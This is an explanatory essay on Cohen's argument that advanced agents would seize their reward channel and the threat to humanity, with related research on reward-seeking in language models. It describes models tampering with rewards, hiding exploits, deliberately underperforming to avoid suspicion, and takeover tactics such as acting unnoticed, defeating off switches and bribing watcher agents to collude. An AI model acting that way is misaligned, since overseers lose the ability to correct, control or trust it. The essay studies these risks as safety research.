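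Cohen also extends the problem beyond reward to inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent watches what people do, infers what they were trying to achieve, and pursues that goal itself. A machine records these actions and passes them to the agent. Cohen explained on Hear This Idea that, under the distal model, people chose their actions for the good those actions would do. Under the proximal model, they chose them so that human-like actions would be entered into the machine. An agent that believed the proximal model would seize the machine to keep such entries coming. Cohen grants that an agent might more plausibly dismiss the proximal model from the start in this case than it would with reward.

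The same ambiguity arises for Dewey's value learner, which treats experience as evidence about its utility function, because evidence other than reward also has to reach the agent through a physical channel. Dewey lets the designers specify how evidence bears on each candidate utility function, so they could rule out candidates that refer to the channel. But to do so, they would have to describe the difference between the world and the channel in terms that fit whatever world-model the agent learns.

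Cohen criticizes Everitt and colleagues more bluntly. In the essay, he calls reward function tampering, in which the agent alters the program that computes its reward, a "phantom" problem for agents that plan with a model of the world. An agent that already has its reward function does not need to learn a model of it, and if it has no model of how the function could change, it will not plan to change it.

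That is true of the current-RF agent that ignores future changes, but Everitt and colleagues propose that agent as a solution. Their standard RL agent also plans with a model, but its model predicts the rewards it will receive, so it accounts for the effects of tampering when it plans. The current-RF agent that plans for changes has to model its reward function too. Both are answers to Cohen's question of why anyone would build an agent that models its reward function. In his own setting, the agent does not know its reward function at all, and rewriting the program that reads the camera would be one more way to intervene in the provision of reward. So he has put this kind of tampering in a broader category more than he has shown that it isn't real.

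Cohen's second criticism concerns Everitt and colleagues' fix for RF-input tampering, in which the agent falsifies the input to its reward function. He argues that the fix works only in a known environment, so designers would have to write a perfect world-model by hand. Everitt and colleagues do not require this, since the predictive model in their fix can keep learning, and they explicitly discuss unknown environments.

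But their condition that the reward function interpret the model's beliefs correctly brings back much of Cohen's worry. In the magic box example, an agent that can put up the paper and take it down has reason to track both the number on the box and the number the camera sees. The designers must then make the reward function respond to the right number, inside a model that no person wrote. Everitt and colleagues say that the beliefs are interpretable "at least in principle", but they give no general method for interpreting them. Cohen overstates what their fix requires, but he is right that it leaves the hardest step to the designers.

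### Do trained models pursue reward?

Turner and Cohen disagree about what training produces, and researchers can now test this on language models. To do so, they must distinguish three kinds of behavior. A model cheats when it gets credit for a task without doing it as intended, tampers when it changes the process that produces its reward, and seeks reward when it acts on its beliefs about what will earn reward. Cheating can be a narrow habit, such as always skipping a difficult test, and a reward-seeking model may work honestly as long as that earns reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that such a model behaves identically to a well-intentioned one whenever the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, rewards what the developers want.

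In the best-known early experiment, which concerned tampering, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that became progressively easier to exploit. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that this happened in under one percent of cases, and that neither retraining against exploitation nor training for harmlessness eliminated it. The review's main reservation is that the sequence of tasks was artificial, so the result shows that models can learn to tamper, but not whether they would in ordinary training.

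Leading models have since cheated without such a sequence. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation by METR, an independent testing organization, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. They also cite Anthropic's report that its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers to a task and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". These cases show models exploiting a scoring process but do not establish that the models were seeking reward.

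To test for that, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about their graders. They did this by training the models further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts, because models given the belief in a prompt sometimes recognized the setup as a test and chose the answer they thought would look good. One copy of a model was trained on documents stating that graders prefer one style of Python code and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents stating the reverse. Any difference in the code the two copies then wrote showed whose preference the model followed. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified the right one. The exception was a model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader's preference on three of four sets of tasks.

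They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive points in an RL run that trained for capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model gave more weight to the grader's preference as training went on, whether the opposing preference came from users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the weight given to each side changed comparatively little.

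Another test used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. One copy had read that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had read the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
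|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about 87 percent of the time even before reading any of the documents, so believing that the grader wanted the task finished did not make it less honest. The large change came from believing that the grader wanted honesty, even though the same documents said that the company's leadership wanted the task done. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern, with a small difference early in training and a large one late. These results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the extra training on invented documents may have changed the models in other ways.

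Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding problems where only passing the tests counted. Both had learned to edit the test files, which was tampering as well as cheating because those files also produced the reward. In one comparison of coding styles, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 points to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training had apparently taught the models something more general than how to edit them.

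These results count against a broad reading of *Reward is not the optimization target*, because ordinary RL made a model more responsive to what it believed would earn reward, at the expense of what its developers wanted. They do not show that the model meets Turner's stricter definition, because the measure does not distinguish between wanting the grader's approval for its own sake and seeking it to protect some other goal, such as avoiding modification. The researchers also supplied the model's beliefs about reward, so the experiments did not test the step Cohen adds, in which an agent finds out for itself where its reward comes from.

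A model's internal activity provides more direct evidence. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, which Højmark and colleagues summarize, the model's unwritten reasoning about graders became more common over training. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward in training. Cohen would predict this if earning a high reward depends partly on thinking about where reward comes from, though suppressing a representation can also make a model worse in general.

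## From control of reward to human extinction

An agent that holds a 1 in front of its own camera has stopped doing useful work, but it has not yet harmed anyone. Cohen's argument that this behavior leads to human extinction depends on two more assumptions, which he discusses in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

Assumption 5 is that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve anything that no conceivable theoretical argument rules out. The argument applies this to taking lasting control of the equipment that delivers the reward, despite human opposition. An agent that can only move chess pieces may have no way to do this, but one that can talk to people or run code probably does.

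Assumption 6 is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at a game, if winning is possible. This is close to true by definition, because Cohen uses "sufficiently advanced" to mean capable of taking over the world. Someone can therefore accept assumption 6 and still doubt that such an agent will ever exist. Cohen does not expect human-level AI to pose this danger, except by helping to create something stronger.

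### The competition for energy

An agent that believes the proximal model wants the camera to see a 1 at every future step. Putting a 1 in front of the camera is easy, but people might later remove it, or a comet might destroy the equipment. On Hear This Idea, Cohen said the agent would reduce its chance of losing maximal reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million if it could.

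The gain is small but real. If a failure would cost the agent all million years of reward, the improvement is worth

1,000,000 · (0.000001 − 0.0000001) = 0.9 years

of maximal reward. A further tenfold cut would be worth 0.09 years. Nothing in the agent's objective counts energy as a cost, so it would spend any amount of spare energy on either improvement.

People are an obstacle to the agent because they might switch it off and because they need some of the same energy to grow food. Leaving them a small share might be a very small loss to the agent, but under the proximal model it has no reason to accept even that. Under the distal model it can have a reason, because if reward depends on whether a real person is satisfied, a takeover might upset that person and lower the reward.

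One commenter on the essay followed the argument up to the agent's intervention but did not see why catastrophe would result without further assumptions. The objection has some force, because assumptions 5 and 6 concern only whether the agent could win. The agent would seek all the energy because it maximizes reward over a very long time with nothing to weigh against it. The conclusion would be weaker if some level of reward counted as good enough, or if there were a real penalty for using energy, though Cohen finds it unclear how to build in such a penalty.

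The agent must also expect more reward from attempting a takeover than from honest work. Suppose honest work earns it h per step indefinitely, a successful takeover earns it 1 per step, and a failed one gets it shut down with no further reward. It should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeds h. That threshold is 60 percent for an agent earning 0.6 and 99 percent for one earning 0.99. Higher rewards for honest work therefore make an agent more cautious, but a patient agent can wait for better odds, and one that expects people to replace it eventually would lose less future reward if it failed.

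### Small hacks and rival agents

An interviewer asked why an agent able to build a comet defense would not change its own code instead. Cohen replied that it might write the maximum value to the memory cell that holds its reward. He said this would be a poor plan by itself, because people would notice and shut the agent down. He therefore expects an advanced agent to do nothing noticeable until people can no longer stop it. For the same reason, he doubts that a somewhat weaker agent would cause a smaller catastrophe.

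In the essay, Cohen argues that common safeguards do not change this. If a person must approve every action, the agent has to gain power through actions that look harmless, but it would have had to avoid suspicion anyway. An off switch fails if the agent has already started a second program that secures the reward without the agent.

Cohen argues that other advanced agents would not protect people either if they also want long-term reward. Suppose people use several moderately advanced agents to watch a stronger one. The stronger agent can offer to run a program that takes over the world and gives all of them maximal reward forever, and the watchers have no reason to refuse. Two equally strong agents could also cooperate, since the same defense against comets would protect both. When the interviewer suggested giving one agent the goal of thwarting the other, Cohen compared this to hoping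 that two basketball players' shots will collide above the basket every time.

The argument is weaker for the watchers than for equals. A watcher has to believe that the stronger agent will keep rewarding it after the watcher can no longer do any harm. A watcher that doubts this may do better to report the offer to people and be rewarded for that. Cohen would have to reply that people cannot depend on such doubts every time. He makes a similar point about AI debate, in which two agents argue before a human judge. If each run independently had an 80 percent chance of being safe, the chance that ten runs were all safe would be about 11 percent.

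### How new the argument is

Ring and Orseau had already argued that a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box would behave like an agent that seeks only to survive. Dewey titled an appendix to his work on value learners "Ultraintelligent Reward Maximizers Behave Badly". In a newsgroup post, Welch (2011) summarized it as an argument that reward maximizers will wirehead if they become too intelligent, which covers the seizure of reward but not a competition for resources.

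The idea that an AI would get rid of people also predates Cohen's paper. Before Ring and Orseau's work, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users were trying to train it to do. In one informal version, AIXI gets rid of all the humans and puts a brick on the reward button. This is Cohen's conclusion in outline, but nobody had proved what a physical approximation of AIXI would do.

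Nick Bostrom also argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI that had seized its reward signal would still seek more resources, because extra defenses and backups could make the signal last longer or fail less often. Even an AI with a limited goal, such as making a fixed number of paperclips, could keep using resources to become more certain that it had succeeded.

Cohen himself made the claim before 2022. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), his paper on a safer design, concludes that algorithms such as AIXI would eventually seek arbitrary power to intervene in the provision of their reward. It adds that this "follows straightforwardly from the directive to maximize reward". A follow-up, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), repeats the claim.

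The 2022 paper's conclusion and its argument about competition for resources had both appeared in earlier work. The paper added an account of how an agent would come to believe the proximal model, and a list of assumptions that critics can dispute one at a time. The list also shows that the conclusion is less straightforward than Cohen's earlier papers suggested.

The conflict over control remains even if one rejects the account of belief. A commenter on the essay noted that Turner's post against treating reward as the goal includes a remark by Quintin Pope that an AI would probably want control of the reward button anyway, to stop people from changing whatever values it already has.

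### The 39 percent estimate

Cohen wrote the essay for a prize competition run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. The question was how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe if people deploy artificial general intelligence by 2070. He puts no time limit on the catastrophe itself. He lists five ways people might survive and deliberately gives each a higher probability than he thinks it has.

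| Route to survival | Optimistic probability |
|---|---|
| Governments in all livable, wealthy places ban dangerous agents and enforce the ban | 20% |
| A group acting without the consent of every affected government stops all dangerous projects, using conventional weapons, spyware or AI too weak to take over | 15% |
| Such a group does this with a very advanced AI that breaks one of the assumptions | 13% |
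| Almost nobody runs such agents carelessly, even though nobody prevents it | 3% |
| Careless developers do run them, but every one of their agents happens to break an assumption | 10% |

The total is 61 percent, which leaves 39 percent for catastrophe. Adding the probabilities gives the highest possible chance of survival, because it assumes that no two routes occur together. If the five routes were independent, the chance of survival would be 1 − 0.80 · 0.85 · 0.87 · 0.97 · 0.90, or about 48 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 52 percent.

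Cohen applies simple arithmetic to guessed probabilities. For the first route, he estimates the chance of a suitable law in each of 12 jurisdictions, including 60 percent for the United States and 90 percent for the European Union. He also estimates the chance that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber would still find somewhere acceptable to live that allowed such work. He then puts the chance of laws everywhere at 30 percent and of successful enforcement at 20 percent, but gives no formula connecting these numbers to the earlier ones. A commenter thought the figures for the European Union and Schmidhuber were hard to reconcile. Cohen replied that they were optimistic figures, not his real beliefs, and that they were logically consistent.

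The last route depends just as much on judgment. Cohen gives a 40 percent chance that assumption 2, on rational learning, fails for at least 40 percent of careless developers' agents, but a 5 percent chance that it fails for at least 90 percent. The route requires every agent to break some assumption, because a single agent that satisfies them all would be enough to kill everyone.

Another commenter pointed out that many estimates of AI risk multiply the probabilities of several steps that must all happen, while Cohen treats catastrophe as the default unless something prevents it. People tend to leave things out, which makes the first kind of estimate too high if they miss a necessary step and Cohen's too high if they miss a way to prevent catastrophe.

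Cohen also gives no probability to the argument being wrong in a way the six assumptions do not cover. If that chance were 20 percent, and people survived in that case, his estimate would fall from 39 percent to about 31. The estimate leaves out other ways advanced AI might kill people, and including them would raise it. Cohen changed the essay's title after a commenter objected that it suggested the estimates themselves had been peer reviewed.

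### Designs that could break an assumption

Cohen thinks several kinds of agent might escape the argument. The simplest is a myopic agent, which may have to give up too much reward for even a short experiment, contrary to assumption 4. He finds it hard to imagine an agent that cares only about the next hour taking over the world. But if the agent could break the clock that ends the hour and keep collecting reward, designers would have to consider how long breaking the clock takes. A myopic agent is also less useful for long projects.

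Cohen's boxed agent, BoMAI, combines a short horizon with physical isolation. The agent and a human operator stay in a sealed room, where the operator asks questions and gives rewards. The agent can learn from all its past sessions, but it tries to maximize only the rewards it gets in the current one, before the door opens. Sensors end the session early if the seal is in danger. When the session ends, the operator leaves with whatever they have learned.

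This design targets assumption 5, because the agent may be unable to affect the outside world in time to raise its reward. It could still manipulate the operator into giving undeserved rewards, but it would gain nothing from getting the operator to do something after leaving. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* proves that, under its assumptions, the agent eventually reaches human-level intelligence and does not seek outside power. The paper offers only informal arguments about the period before then. The algorithm is also impractical to run.

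A pessimistic agent violates assumption 2. It keeps a set of plausible world-models and judges each plan by whichever model predicts the least reward for it. For an unfamiliar plan, such as seizing the camera, at least one model will probably predict disaster, so the agent does not try it. When every option looks bad, the agent asks a human mentor to act. Cohen's theoretical version eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor. How far it can surpass the mentor depends on how pessimistic its designers make it.

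Goal information is any observation that the agent treats as evidence about its goal. Limiting it can make it impossible for the agent to test the proximal model against the distal one. Cohen's examples include an agent that infers its goal from the state the world was in when the agent first observed it, and Everitt's counterfactual reward agent, which Cohen considers the most likely to work as intended. In the magic box example, an agent that could not tell which model was correct would put a 1 in front of the camera and defend it, but would also try to raise the number on the box. Reward stays between 0 and 1, so neither aim overwhelms the other. If the box were a flawed measure, trying to raise its number would give people less protection.

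### Staying close to human behavior

Cohen's own preference is for developers to use only imitation learners, which predict what a person would do and do it. No person has ever taken over the world, so he thinks an accurate imitator would be unlikely to. An imitator has little chance of far surpassing people, however, so developers often train it further with RL while penalizing it for moving too far from the original. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single choice of action a, it is

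KL(π‖β) = Σ_a π(a) · log(π(a)/β(a)),

where π(a) is the probability that the new agent takes the action and β(a) is the probability under the imitator. It measures how much evidence the agent's actions give, on average, that they came from π and not β.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show that this penalty can fail even when the imitator reasons ideally. Their imitator considers every computable explanation of human behavior and favors short programs. According to the theorem in the 2024 preprint, for any utility function U, any event E that has not happened before, and any target value v below the best achievable, some policy exceeds the target once E occurs. Its divergence from the imitator, measured in bits, is at most

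d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ).

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant.

The proof takes each program that could explain the human data and adds an instruction to pursue U once E happens. Because E has never happened, the altered program fits the data as well as the original. If the instruction takes 20 extra bits, the imitator must still give the altered programs about a millionth of the weight of the originals. An RL agent can wait for E and then act on that small probability, for a penalty of at most about 20 bits. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and that number falls extremely slowly. If U is total reward, the agent's policy may include seizing control of the reward.

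To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent based on the language model Mixtral to play a teacher. An unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student, and the agent received more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The researchers limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

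With the larger budget, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Silence used the budget mostly at the start, and continuing it used little more. GPT-3.5, as judge, rated the original model's teaching above this agent's 88.7 percent of the time. With the smaller budget, the agent fell silent less consistently, but the judge still rated the original higher 84.7 percent of the time.

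This supports the idea that an agent can use a small budget to switch to simple behavior that people would rarely show, but it does not confirm the whole theorem. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to earning a high reward, and neither Mixtral nor the training was strong enough to test a takeover.

The proposed fix is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the person. If the true model is among them, any limit on the agent's divergence from this imitator also holds for its divergence from the real person. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. The researchers had no practical way to build this imitator, so they could not test it.

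### Catastrophe from a misspecified objective

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a similar warning in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, but in their argument the agent does not take over the reward channel. Their agent knows its environment and maximizes a fixed proxy reward r̂, which designers chose before the agent learned about that environment. The proxy depends only on outcomes and differs from the designers' true preferences r*. In one example, an agent managing a power grid reduces the number of recorded outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, which risks a much larger blackout.

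They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot that acts at random will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random objective may rearrange the world into something terrible. They call an outcome catastrophic when its value falls below a threshold V† set between these two cases. This does not necessarily mean extinction. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true preferences:

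I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximizes the best objective chosen without knowing the designers' preferences. D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses with the given probabilities of heads.

The bound depends heavily on these inputs. With V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01 and p equal to one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is not obviously out of reach. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes and designers might need a list of millions or billions. The theorem also treats the values of different outcomes as independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is bad learns nothing about similar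 ones. A second version lets the agent generalize within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups.

The danger in Marklund and colleagues' result comes from giving the agent a fixed but flawed goal. Cohen's magic box excludes that problem, since the number on the box is exactly right. His agent fails because it must infer its goal from a signal it can control. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers could reduce the danger by using human feedback to update the goal as the agent works, but an agent that learns its goal this way would face the ambiguity Cohen describes.
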